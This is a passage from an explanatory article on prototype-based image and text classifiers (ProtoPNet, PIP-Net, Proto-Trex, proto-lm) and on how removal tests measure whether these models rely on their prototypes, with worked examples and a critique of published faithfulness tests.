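# Testing whether a model relies on its prototypes by removing them

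## What a prototype model is and what it means to rely on a prototype

A prototype model is a classifier that compares each input with a set of learned examples, called prototypes, and computes its answer from the similarities. The network stores each prototype as a vector, a list of numbers. Training usually ties that vector to all or part of one training example, such as a woodpecker's head in a photograph or a sentence in a review, so that users can see what it stands for. When the model classifies a new input, users see the closest prototypes beside it as the explanation of the answer.

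Most of the research concerns images. In *This looks like what?*, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on models whose prototypes stand for parts of objects, and counted 42 on images and two on text. They give three reasons why researchers regard the design as interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. Anyone can check the first two by reading the code. The third is an empirical matter, and much of the survey lists ways that prototypes fall short: some are duplicates, some show background scenery, and some are illustrated by pictures that do not line up with the region the model matched.

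Many other explanation methods analyse a trained model from outside. A saliency map, for example, estimates which pixels mattered to an image classifier and colours them. A prototype model instead shows the similarity scores from which it computes its answer, so they don't have to be estimated. But a score can be part of the computation without affecting the result. Experimenters check for this with removal tests, also known as ablations, in which they remove a prototype, its similarity score or the part of the input it matched, and measure how the output changes.

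### How ProtoPNet computes a class score

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018; conference version 2019) introduced the standard design. Its model, ProtoPNet (short for prototypical part network), learned to tell apart 200 bird species in photographs.

The image first passes through a feature extractor, an ordinary convolutional network with its original classification layer removed. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the extractor produces a grid of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each cell corresponds roughly to one patch of the photograph, but its vector can also reflect things well outside that patch, because the network's layers pool information from neighbouring areas.

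Next comes the comparison. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, so 2,000 for the birds, and each is a vector of the same length as a cell's. For every prototype the network computes the squared distance *d*² to each of the 49 cells, converts each distance into a similarity, and keeps the highest one. This highest similarity is the prototype's activation:

*a*ⱼ = max over all cells of log( (*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + ε) )

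Here *j* numbers the prototypes and ε is a small positive constant that keeps the fraction finite when a cell matches the prototype exactly. The activation is higher when the closest cell is nearer to the prototype. In one illustration by Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow gives an activation of 3.954 for a prototype of that species' head, and 1.447 for a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow, a similar bird. The formula gives every prototype a positive activation on every image, since the logarithm approaches zero only as the distance grows without limit.

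The last step is a weighted sum. A linear layer without a constant term turns the activations into one score per class, the class's logit:

*z*ₖ = Σⱼ *w*ₖⱼ · *a*ⱼ

where *w*ₖⱼ is the weight that links prototype *j* to class *k*. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The product *w*ₖⱼ · *a*ⱼ is the prototype's contribution to the class, and a list of the contributions is what Chen and colleagues call a scoring sheet. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker their sheet shows an activation of 6.499 for a head prototype and 4.392 for a wing prototype. With both weights at 1, the value at which training begins, these two lines would add 10.891 to the woodpecker logit.

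Training has three stages, and each affects what removing a prototype does later. The first stage trains the extractor and the prototypes but keeps the last layer fixed, with a weight of 1 from each prototype to its own class and −0.5 to every other class. The training objective penalises wrong answers. It also rewards the network when each image has some patch close to a prototype of its own class, and when the image's patches are far from the prototypes of other classes.

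The next step, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest cell vector from any training image of the same class. Each prototype is then numerically identical to the representation of a real patch, which justifies showing a photograph next to the number. Because projection moves the vectors, it could change the model's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move little enough and the top class leads the runner-up by a sufficient margin. With ten prototypes per class, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 logits, so the guarantee covers only very confident answers.

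The final stage of training freezes everything else and re-optimises the last layer, with a penalty that pushes the weights between prototypes and classes they don't belong to from −0.5 towards zero. Some of these weights can stay negative because the original ProtoPNet design has only this penalty, although Elhadri and colleagues describe the final weights as constrained to be positive. If a prototype has a negative weight to a class, removing it raises that class's logit instead of lowering it.

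To display a prototype, the software enlarges the grid of similarities to the size of the training photograph and cuts out the smallest rectangle that contains the top five per cent of values. The vector matches the cell exactly, but the rectangle is just a reasonable choice about how to picture it, and the class score does not depend on that choice.

### How PIP-Net differs

Later models changed most parts of this design but kept the weighted sum. The variant that matters most for removal tests is PIP-Net (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023). Each channel of its feature extractor, meaning each position in a cell's list of numbers, is itself a prototype, so there are no separate prototype vectors. The channel's value in a cell is how strongly that prototype is present there. A softmax across the channels makes the values in each cell add up to 1, which pushes every patch towards a single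 prototype. The network takes each channel's maximum over the grid as the activation, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by non-negative weights. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) writes the last step as **o** = **p**Ω, the same formula as ProtoPNet's, where **p** is the row of activations and Ω is the table of weights.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) points out that a model without prototype vectors needs no projection. But without projection, a prototype is no longer identical to one training patch. The user instead sees the training patches on which the channel scores highest, typically ten, and has to work out what they have in common.

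PIP-Net's design affects prototype removal in three ways. Because its weights are non-negative, removing a prototype can lower a class score or leave it unchanged, but cannot raise it. An activation of zero can naturally be read as "this part is absent", which is not the case in ProtoPNet. PIP-Net also applies no softmax to the class scores at test time, so that it can abstain by giving every class a near-zero score. An experimenter who wants to measure a change in probability therefore has to convert the scores to probabilities first. The sheets are also much shorter than ProtoPNet's. On the bird photographs, Nauta and colleagues report about 495 prototypes in use, of which about ten are active for a given image and four count towards the predicted class, while a ProtoPNet for the same task uses 2,000.

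### Three senses of reliance

Suppose a model labels a photograph "red-bellied woodpecker" and shows a prototype of a woodpecker's head beside its answer. Saying that the model relies on this prototype could mean at least three things, each of which requires different evidence.

Relying on a prototype could mean that the prototype's activation enters the sum, which we can call arithmetic reliance. This can be checked from the weights without an experiment. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as not using a prototype when every last-layer weight of that prototype is zero. But arithmetic reliance is too easy to satisfy. Since no ProtoPNet activation ever reaches zero, every prototype with a non-zero weight enters the computation for every image. The woodpecker score depends arithmetically on the woodpecker-wing prototype,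 and the final woodpecker probability also depends on the gull prototypes.

Relying on a prototype could mean that the output would have been different without it. Removal tests measure this kind of reliance, called counterfactual reliance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares a case where some factor is present with an otherwise identical case where it is absent. An experimenter can come closer to this ideal with a neural network than most scientists can, because everything else can be kept the same. But the experimenter still has to decide what counts as removing the prototype and which output to compare. For example, removing a prototype may change a class's logit by two and its probability by eight percentage points without changing the predicted class.

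The remark could also mean that the output depends on the content shown to the user. A user who sees a head concludes that the bird's head mattered. Most people will interpret the screen as showing this content reliance, which is the meaning that goes furthest beyond the arithmetic. It can fail even where removing the prototype changes the answer. The matching cell's vector may result from something elsewhere in the photograph. Or the match may depend on a property that the display doesn't identify, since it pairs two patches without indicating whether they agree in colour, shape or texture. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ...*, designed an additional explanation for ProtoPNet's prototypes to fill this gap.

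A prototype may also stand for several things at once. Nauta and colleagues give the example of clip-art pictures of two children who are happy when there is a sun or a dog in the scene and sad when there is neither. A model that learns to bring pictures of the same class together can end up with one prototype for both sun and dog. If the user is shown a sun as the prototype's picture, the explanation is wrong whenever a dog activated the prototype, even though deleting the prototype would spoil the answer in both cases. The problem also occurs with real photographs. For bird photographs, Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that best matched each prototype and computed how often the same body part appeared in them. The average was 0.44 on training images for a ProtoPNet, 0.63 for a PIP-Net with the same type of extractor and 0.92 for a PIP-Net with a newer one. These are the PIP-Net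 team's own measurements, and a low value does not prove that any particular explanation is wrong, since a prototype may encode a colour that several parts share. But at 0.44, it is risky to infer from a picture of a head that the prototype matched the head. Even in PIP-Net, Michalski and colleagues found prototypes that mixed throats and heads of different colours.

This bears on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what the model used to reach its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces people. They worry that a judge who sees a defendant's risk score with a convincing explanation will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Jacovi and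 Goldberg would keep human opinion out of tests of faithfulness altogether, because an unfaithful explanation can still convince people, and because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against assuming that a model is interpretable because of its design. They argue that models labelled "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as methods that explain a model from outside. Researchers once treated attention weights in language models as interpretable by construction, and later experiments cast doubt on that. The argument seems right for prototype models, except that a complete scoring sheet is faithful about the sum, and no experiment could show otherwise. But a user usually sees only the top few lines, with pictures, and it is an open question how well those describe what determined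 the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest measuring faithfulness in degrees, for a given model, task or region of inputs, because an explanation shorter than the computation must leave something out.

### What an experimenter can take away

Covert and colleagues compared 26 explanation methods that work by removing features of the input, and found that three choices define each method: how to remove the feature, which aspect of the model's behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the measurements. These choices apply fairly easily to prototypes, since prototype activations are the input features of the last layer. The choice of how to remove a prototype matters most.

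Setting all of a prototype's weights to zero permanently removes it from the model for every input, while setting only one of them to zero disconnects it from a single class.

One can remove the activation on one input at a time, but the linear layer still needs a number in its place, called the replacement value. Zero is the obvious candidate, and for the logits of that input it gives the same result as deleting the weights. In PIP-Net, zero means that the part is absent. In ProtoPNet, it would mean that the nearest patch of the photograph is infinitely far from the prototype, which no patch can be; even the sparrow with the wrong head scored 1.447. An average over other images, or a value copied from another input, is closer to what the last layer normally receives, but it tests what would happen if the match were ordinary rather than missing. Covert and colleagues argue for averaging over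 the values that the removed feature takes given the observed values of the remaining features, because they hold that only this is consistent with the rules of probability. As the example below shows, that recommendation has a drawback when two prototypes occur together.

One can remove the matched region from the input, for instance by painting over the patch, and run the whole network again. Of the removals described here, only this one changes what the user sees, so it comes closest to testing content reliance. It is also the least precise. ProtoPNet takes the maximum over all cells, so removing the best patch only lowers the activation to that of the next-best patch, which may be nearly as good. Painting over the patch also alters the vectors of neighbouring cells, and with them the activations of other prototypes, so a change in the output is no longer the effect of one prototype.

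Finally, one can remove the prototype and re-optimise the remaining weights, which is called refitting. Removal without refitting measures how much this particular model, with its existing weights, depended on the prototype, whereas refitting tests whether the prototype is needed for the task, given the other prototypes. Removal can therefore have a large effect before refitting and none afterwards.

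The usual quantities to measure are the logit, the probability, the predicted class on one input, and accuracy over a set of inputs. These can disagree, even in a small example.

### A worked example

For example, a model might have two classes and three prototypes. Prototypes 1 and 2 belong to class A, and prototype 3 belongs to class B. Each prototype has a weight of 2 to its own class and 0 to the other. For one input, the prototypes' activations are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The logit of A is then 2 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4, the logit of B is 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, and the softmax gives A a probability of 0.88.

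| What the experimenter does | Logit of A | Logit of B | Probability of A | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 1.4 | 0.88 | A |
| Sets activation 1 to zero | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.55 | A |
| Sets activation 2 to zero | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.60 | A |
| Sets activations 1 and 2 to zero | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.20 | B |
| Sets activation 1 to an average of 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0.77 | A |

Nobody needs to run an experiment to fill in the logit columns. Replacing an activation lowers the logit by the weight times the difference between the old and new values, which is 2 × (0.9 − 0) = 1.8 when the replacement is zero and 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8 when it is the average. In any model with a linear last layer, the change in logit can be calculated this way from the scoring sheet, so a reported fall in the logit after zeroing the top prototype confirms only that the code computes the sum correctly. Anyone who has all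 the logits can also calculate the probabilities.

An experiment of this kind becomes informative when it goes beyond the sheet for one input. How often the answer flips across a thousand inputs depends on how the activations and margins are distributed, which no single sheet shows. Painting over a region sends the input back through the extractor, whose response can't be read directly from the weights. The effect of refitting can't be read from them either. If a model has further non-linear layers between the prototypes and the output, a prototype's contribution is no longer a simple product, and removing it can have effects that the sheet doesn't show.

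The measured effect of removing a prototype also depends on the replacement value. Replacing activation 1 with zero lowers the probability of A by 33 percentage points, while replacing it with 0.5 lowers the probability by 11. Zero describes an input in which the part is missing, and 0.5 describes one in which it is moderately present, so neither figure is the true importance of prototype 1. A result is hard to interpret unless the replacement value is reported with it.

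In the answer column, A still wins when either prototype 1 or prototype 2 is removed alone, but loses when both are removed. An experimenter who removed one prototype at a time and looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that neither matters. This happens because the prototypes are redundant, meaning that two or more carry the same evidence, so removing one has little effect as long as another remains. The redundancy is in the decision, since either prototype is enough for A to win. In the logits, the two contributions are separate and add up.

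Tests that erase parts of an input usually assume that the parts contribute independently, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list but decline to endorse. In a prototype model, this assumption holds for how the activations determine the logits. It fails for the softmax and the predicted class, which depend on all the contributions together. It also fails for the activations themselves, because several of them come from the same patches through the same extractor.

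Redundancy can also hide a prototype's weight on the scoring sheet. Suppose training had produced two identical copies of prototype 1, each with a weight of 1 where the original has 2. The model would produce the same logits, and so the same answers, on every input. But removing one copy would lower A's logit by only 0.9 and its probability from 0.88 to 0.75, whereas removing the original lowered the probability to 0.55. The prototype's measured importance would therefore drop by half or more. Something like this happens in practice. Nauta and colleagues point to duplicate prototypes in ProtoPNet, and Elhadri and colleagues attribute redundancy to the fixed number of prototypes per class, since a part that distinguishes a group of classes has to be learned again for each of them.

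Prototypes that don't look alike can also substitute for each other. When Donnelly and colleagues removed one prototype from a bird model and let the other weights adjust, the weight of a fairly different prototype roughly doubled to compensate. In the example, a weight of 4.25 on prototype 2 would bring the logit of A back to 3.4 after prototype 1 is removed. Someone checking the pictures for duplicates would miss such a pair.

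The replacement values that Covert and colleagues recommend can be misleading when prototypes are correlated. Suppose that prototypes 1 and 2 always rise and fall together, so that prototype 1 scores 0.9 whenever prototype 2 scores 0.8. On those inputs, the average of activation 1 given activation 2 is also 0.9, so the replacement changes nothing, and the test assigns no effect to a prototype that supplies more than half of A's logit. This result is correct about information, since activation 1 adds none once activation 2 is known, but it is misleading about what the model computed, which is what counterfactual reliance was supposed to describe.

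Removing prototypes in groups as well as singly can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. One principled way to combine the results is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among players. It averages the effect of removing a prototype over all possible removal orders, and Covert and colleagues defend its advantages at length. If we only measure whether A wins, single removals give prototypes 1 and 2 an importance of zero each, while the Shapley value gives them one half each, which seems the better description. For the probability of A, it assigns about 0.37 to prototype 1 and 0.32 to prototype 2, which together account for the whole fall from 0.88 to 0.20. The method requires a removal for every non-empty combination of prototypes, so the number grows from three for two prototypes to 1,023 for the ten that ProtoPNet assigns to a single class.

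## Removing the strongest prototype from a review classifier

Text classifiers can use the same kind of scoring sheet as image classifiers. *Interactively Generating Explanations for Transformer-based Language Models* (Schramowski, Friedrich and colleagues, 2021) introduces Proto-Trex, which classifies reviews as positive or negative. It adds ten prototypes, five for each class, and a linear layer on top of an existing language model. Training changes only the prototypes and the linear layer, so the language model is a fixed feature extractor.

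Schramowski and colleagues tried five language models and ran the removal test on two of them, SBERT and GPT-2. SBERT condenses a whole text into one vector, so each prototype stands for a complete training review. GPT-2 produces a vector for every token (a word or part of a word), and each prototype stands for four tokens. A prototype's activation is its cosine similarity to the input, which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Its importance score is its contribution to a class's logit.

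### The scores for one restaurant review

One of their examples is the review "I really like the good food and kind service here." The SBERT version classifies it as positive and lists four prototypes:

| Opening words of the prototype | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem in the middle of Mandalay Bay!" | 0.52 | 8.07 | 4.20 |
| "Incredibly delicious!!! Service was great and food was awesome." | 0.84 | 3.04 | 2.55 |
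| "I found this place very inviting and welcoming." | 0.90 | 1.21 | 1.10 |
| "This place is really high quality" | 0.79 | 1.16 | 0.92 |

The four listed contributions add up to 8.77, and removing the largest leaves 4.57. The fifth positive prototype isn't listed, so it can add at most 0.92. Removing the strongest prototype therefore eliminates a little under half of the evidence from the positive prototypes. Whether the answer would change depends on the negative class's logit, which isn't in the explanation.

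The strongest prototype is the one least similar to the review. It mentions neither food nor service, and it contributes the most only because its weight is nearly seven times that of the third prototype. Someone ranking the prototypes by similarity would have picked the third, which supplies an eighth of the total. Proto-Trex's importance scores avoid this mistake, but *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports it in two later text models, ProtoTEx and proto-lm, whose designers chose which prototypes to display by similarity alone.

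The strongest prototype for a review can also change without any change in accuracy. When Schramowski and colleagues let users shorten the prototypes, the model's accuracy on restaurant reviews stayed at 93.64 per cent. But for the same review, the "Incredibly delicious" prototype now contributed the most, at 4.22, and "Oliver Rocks!" was no longer among the top four. The strongest prototype therefore depends on the model's particular weights.

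### The test on film reviews

The removal test appears in a 2022 revision of the paper, which lists Friedrich first and has the title *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*. For each film review, the researchers removed the prototype with the highest importance score and measured accuracy again. They repeated this for versions of the model that users had revised by, for example, replacing a prototype they found unhelpful with a sentence of their own. The accuracies are means of five runs:

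| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 80.05 | 69.66 | 10.39 |
| SBERT, revised by users | 80.24 | 70.76 | 9.48 |
| GPT-2 | 84.57 | 49.91 | 34.66 |
| GPT-2, revised by users | 84.80 | 55.74 | 29.06 |

Removing one prototype brought GPT-2's accuracy close to 50 per cent, which means that many answers flipped. It doesn't show that the model was reduced to guessing between the two classes, because accuracy in this test can fall below chance. The experimenter always removes evidence from whichever class is ahead, and if that reversed every answer, accuracy would fall to 15.43 per cent, the share of answers that were originally wrong. The remaining prototypes may still carry plenty of information about the review.

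Accuracy also hides how many answers flipped, because some wrong answers become right. If *A* is the accuracy before removal, *f* the share of right answers that flip and *g* the share of wrong answers that flip, then

accuracy after removal = *A*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *A*)*g*

For GPT-2, *f* must lie between 0.41, if no wrong answer flips, and 0.59, if all of them do. For SBERT, the range is 0.13 to 0.38. The true values are probably towards the upper ends, since a model's wrong answers tend to have narrower margins than its right ones. A direct count of flips would have been more informative. Serrano and Smith point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) that a test of this kind doesn't need the true labels, because an explanation can be faithful to a wrong answer.

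Alongside the removal test, the 2022 revision reports another test of faithfulness that does not involve prototypes. It uses film reviews in which people have marked the words that justify the label. Deleting those words from the input lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.22 with SBERT and 0.12 with GPT-2. Keeping only those words raised it by 0.08 with SBERT and lowered it by 0.02 with GPT-2. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined both measures for the words that a model gives as its reasons. With human-marked words, they measure whether the classifier is sensitive to the words that people find relevant, and the same test could be run on a classifier with no prototypes. Deleting the marked words also affected SBERT more than GPT-2, whereas removing the top prototype affected GPT-2 far more.

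### Does the fall confirm faithfulness?

Schramowski and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as confirmation that the explanations are faithful, but accuracy was almost certain to fall. The strongest prototype contributes most to the predicted class, and training pushes it to respond to that class and not the other. Removing it therefore narrows the predicted class's lead on almost every review. This changes some answers from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, but the model starts with far more right answers. For accuracy to hold steady, wrong answers would have had to flip at four times the rate of right ones with SBERT, and at five and a half times the rate with GPT-2.

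A failed test would also have been hard to interpret. If accuracy hadn't changed, the natural conclusion would have been that the prototypes were redundant, and the explanation could still have been true.

Removing the strongest prototype caused a smaller fall in both models after users revised them. A better explanation than a loss of faithfulness is that the revisions spread the evidence more evenly, so a larger fall need not mean a more faithful explanation. Schramowski and colleagues give an example from the restaurant data, a lukewarm review saying that staff were available but had limited knowledge. The original model's top three contributions were 4.01, 1.00 and 0.73, so removing the first would take away 70 per cent of their sum. A user then replaced the first prototype with "They offer a bad service." The top three became 1.63, 1.58 and 1.08, and removing the first would take away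 only 38 per cent. No single prototype dominates the revised explanation, but it describes the model's computation no less accurately than the original did.

The size of the fall in accuracy shows how much of the evidence comes from one prototype, relative to the model's usual margin. Removing the top prototype changed GPT-2's answer for at least four in ten of the film reviews it had classified correctly, so a user who sees only that prototype is seeing one that was necessary for those answers. With SBERT, most correct answers stayed the same after the removal, so the top prototype alone is a poor summary of why the model gave them.

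This concentration is a little surprising, because Schramowski and colleagues penalise large weights partly to stop the network from relying too much on one prototype. But their penalty grows with the sum of the weights' absolute values, so it limits the total weight without encouraging the network to spread it across prototypes. One weight of 8 incurs the same penalty as four weights of 2.

Even when a model's answer depends on a prototype, the model may be able to do the task without it. When Schramowski and colleagues removed one influential prototype from the SBERT restaurant model and retrained the last layer, accuracy fell only from 93.64 to 93.61 per cent. This result is only loosely comparable with the one for film reviews, because the data differ and the same prototype was missing for every review. But it is consistent with the content of the prototypes, most of which are general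 praise or general complaint and could easily replace one another.

### The missing control

The appendix gives intervals of about 0.3 points either way for accuracy before removal, but none for accuracy afterwards. The missing intervals hardly matter for the falls themselves, which are very large, but they matter more for comparing the original and revised SBERT models, whose falls differ by less than a point. The lack of a comparison with removing some other prototype is a more serious omission.

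Removing the strongest prototype may not distinguish a model that relies mainly on one prototype from a model that relies equally on several. Suppose the predicted class has five prototypes and a logit of 10, and the other class has a logit of 8.4. If each prototype contributes 2.0, removing any one of them leaves 8.0 and flips the answer. If one prototype contributes 6 and the other four contribute 1 each, removing the strongest leaves 4 and also flips the answer. Removing a randomly chosen prototype of the predicted class would distinguish the two models, because the answer would always flip in the first but would flip in the second only when the dominant prototype was chosen.

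The random prototype has to come from the predicted class. A draw from all ten prototypes would pick one from the opposing class half the time. Removing that one would strengthen the prediction, so the top prototype would look important by comparison even in the first model. The experimenter should also average over several draws, as *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) does with ten random sets of components.

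Before the Proto-Trex test was designed, Serrano and Smith had run a similar test on text classifiers that use attention weights, numbers that determine how much each part of a text counts in the model's summary of it. They removed the highest weight, and separately a random one, and compared how often the answer changed. In their main model, only removing the highest weight changed the answer for roughly 8 to 12 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset. For 84 to 90 per cent, neither removal changed it. In some other cases, only removing the random weight changed it. These cases were informative because an attention weight is only a multiplier and doesn't measure how much the output depends on what it multiplies.

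The control would be less informative in Proto-Trex. If each prototype supports only its own class, removing the one with the largest contribution always lowers the logit at least as much as removing a random one from the same class, so the control can only show the size of the difference. The control does test the ranking when designers choose prototypes by similarity, as Koulogeorge and colleagues found that some do. In the restaurant example, that method would select the third prototype, whose removal lowers the logit by 1.10. Removing one of the other three at random would lower it by 2.56 on average. This comparison would show that the choice was wrong, whereas measuring the logit only before and after removing the third prototype would show a fall and seem to confirm the choice.

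Some later models allow a comparison whose outcome isn't known in advance. The model in *Prototype Language Models* (2026) predicts the next word partly through prototypes and partly through a residual path that bypasses them, so it could in principle have relied mostly on the bypass. In experiments on simple children's stories, removing the prototypes raised the prediction error much more than removing the bypass did, in every setting compared. This comparison isn't possible for Proto-Trex, which has no bypass.

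### The vector and the text beside it

With SBERT, the vector removed in the test corresponds to the text the user reads, because training includes projection, as in ProtoPNet. Projection lowered accuracy on film reviews from 83.23 to 80.05 per cent. Schramowski and colleagues found projection unsuitable for GPT-2 and did not use it there. The text displayed for a GPT-2 prototype is only the nearest training example, and it takes no part in the computation. The more dramatic of the two results, the fall to 49.91 per cent, therefore concerns vectors that the displayed texts only approximate.

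Koulogeorge and colleagues raise this objection against similar removal tests on proto-lm. They argue that these tests leave out the explanation, since they don't use the displayed text, and that the results are meaningless until someone projects the prototypes. In proto-lm and ProtoTEx, they measured a gap between every prototype and the training text that represented it. Calling the results meaningless seems too strong, because the tests do measure how much the output depends on the vectors, and the text might still describe a prototype well if the gap is small. But removing a vector can't show whether the gap is small, because the effect is the same whatever text is displayed for it.

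Projection doesn't show why the prototype matched the review, either. The prototype's vector corresponds exactly to the text "Oliver Rocks!", and it supplied nearly half of the listed evidence about a review of food and service. The two texts presumably match because both are enthusiastic, but neither the importance score nor the removal test can confirm that.

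## Removing and keeping ranked groups of prototypes

Proto-Trex has only ten prototypes, so removing one takes away a noticeable share of the evidence. Some text models have a thousand, and removing one would usually change very little. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) removed prototypes in groups instead. For each text, they ranked all the prototypes, removed a group from the top or bottom of the ranking, and measured how far the model's output fell. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the group and removing all the other prototypes.

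### The group test on proto-lm

Their model, proto-lm, adds prototypes to a language model such as BERT, RoBERTa or BART. An attention layer combines the vectors of a text's tokens into one vector, and proto-lm compares this vector with every prototype. A prototype's activation is the inverse of its distance from the text's vector, so nearer prototypes have higher activations. A linear layer turns the activations into logits. Every class has the same number of prototypes, and the linear layer's weights start at 1 from a prototype to its own class and −0.5 to the others, as in ProtoPNet. Xie and colleagues tried totals of 100 to 1,400 prototypes and found that accuracy improved little beyond about 1,000.

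Removing prototypes in groups suits this model because its training encourages redundancy. For each training text, the training objective pulls a set number of prototypes of the correct class towards the text, starting with the farthest. When Xie and colleagues raised that number, many more prototypes shared the same nearest training text, and accuracy rose slightly. In a model with a thousand prototypes, the top one per cent is ten prototypes, and several of them may represent the same review. Removing the group takes out most of these near-copies, which would remain if only one prototype were removed.

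The ranking is by activation. For each input, Xie and colleagues took the 1, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of prototypes with the highest activations, or the same percentage with the lowest, and set their weights to zero. Writing *z* for the logit of the predicted class and *G* for the group, they computed

comprehensiveness = ( *z* − *z* without *G* ) / *z*

sufficiency = ( *z* − *z* with only *G* ) / *z*

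If the group matters, removing it should lower the logit a lot, so comprehensiveness should be high. If the group is nearly enough to produce the answer, keeping it alone should lower the logit very little, so sufficiency should be low. Xie and colleagues adapted both measures from DeYoung and colleagues, who had defined them for words, and added the division by the original logit.

Xie and colleagues ran the test on four datasets. SST-2 and SST-5 contain film reviews graded on two and five levels. In QNLI, the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and in MNLI, it is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Comprehensiveness generally rose as they removed more of the top prototypes, and sufficiency generally fell as they kept more of them. Removing the bottom prototypes had a relatively small effect, while keeping only the bottom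 ones lowered the logit a lot. They conclude that the prototypes influence the model's decisions and that the explanations are faithful.

### One measurement under two names

The four trends amount to two, because comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to 1 for any group of prototypes. The logit is the sum of all the prototypes' contributions. Comprehensiveness is the share that comes from the group, and sufficiency is the share that comes from the prototypes outside it. If removing the top 10 per cent of prototypes lowers the logit by 30 per cent, keeping only those prototypes must lower it by 70 per cent. The rise in comprehensiveness and the fall in sufficiency are therefore the same result, and so are the two findings about the bottom prototypes.

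This wouldn't be so if the formulas used probabilities, as *Proto-lm* suggests by describing the formulas as measuring the model's confidence. In the worked example with three prototypes, prototype 1 contributes 1.8 of class A's logit of 3.4. Its comprehensiveness is 0.53 and its sufficiency 0.47, so by the logit it provides only about half of the support for A. But keeping only prototype 1 also removes prototype 3, which is the evidence for class B. The logits become 1.8 and 0, and the probability of A falls only from 0.88 to 0.86, so by the model's confidence prototype 1 is almost sufficient by itself. As a share of the original probability, its sufficiency is 0.03 and its comprehensiveness 0.38.

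Neither version describes sufficiency in a very strong sense, because both set every other activation to zero. A set of prototypes that is enough under that condition may not be enough when the other activations take different values. The choice between logits and probabilities still matters, because the model's prediction depends on how the classes compare, and a single logit leaves out the other classes.

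Dividing by the logit also causes a problem when the winning logit is negative. Suppose a five-class model has ten prototypes per class and still has its starting weights. A text activates the ten prototypes of the predicted class at 0.8 and the other forty at 0.5. The predicted class's logit is 10 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 40 × 0.5 = −2, and it wins because every other class has −6.5. Removing five of its prototypes lowers its logit to −6 and raises the others to −4.5, so the answer changes. Yet comprehensiveness is −2, which wrongly suggests that the removal strengthened the original answer. Training changes the weights, so this may not have happened in the experiments, but the formula allows it.

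### How large a fall would be surprising

If every prototype contributed equally to the logit, removing *k* per cent of them would lower the logit by *k* per cent. Comprehensiveness is therefore almost certain to rise as the removed group grows, and only the amount by which it exceeds *k* per cent could be informative.

Even the excess needs care, because prototypes belong to classes. Training places a text near the prototypes of its own class, so those tend to come first in the ranking. They are also the ones with positive weights to the predicted class. Suppose that they all contribute equally and that prototypes of other classes contribute nothing. The logit then falls faster than *k*, by an amount that depends on the number of classes:

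| Share of prototypes removed from the top (%) | Fall with two classes (%) | Fall with three classes (%) | Fall with five classes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In this imaginary model, all prototypes of a class matter equally, so their order within the class is arbitrary. The model would still produce every trend that Xie and colleagues report. Comprehensiveness would rise steeply, and removing the bottom prototypes would have no effect until the removed group included prototypes of the predicted class. The results would show that the ranking identifies the prototypes that matter most only if the falls exceeded the figures in the table for the same number of classes.

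The comparison with the bottom group shows that activation is related to contribution. If it weren't, removing the bottom group would lower the logit about as much as removing the top group. So proto-lm's ranking at least separates prototypes that support the answer from those that don't. Removing random prototypes of the predicted class would have tested the ranking within that class.

Xie and colleagues included a random condition in another experiment, which removes no prototypes and tests whether people can predict the model's output. Three crowd workers judged each of 50 texts from SST-2 and 50 from QNLI. Shown the five nearest prototypes, they matched the model's output for 90.0 per cent of the SST-2 texts and 92.0 per cent of the QNLI texts. With random prototypes, the figures were 42.3 and 48.7 per cent. But the workers also saw each prototype's label. In the sample questionnaire,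 all five matched reviews are labelled "positive", so a worker could give the right answer without reading them. Many workers seem to have followed the labels, because workers who judged the SST-2 reviews directly should have agreed with an accurate classifier much more often than the 42.3 per cent seen with random prototypes.

### The designers' own criticism

Two years later, the three designers of proto-lm took back their conclusion in a paper by Koulogeorge and colleagues. They call the group test faulty and blame it for a false sense of faithfulness. They criticize proto-lm and two other text models, ProtoTEx and ProtoPatient, and identify two ways in which explanations from such models go wrong.

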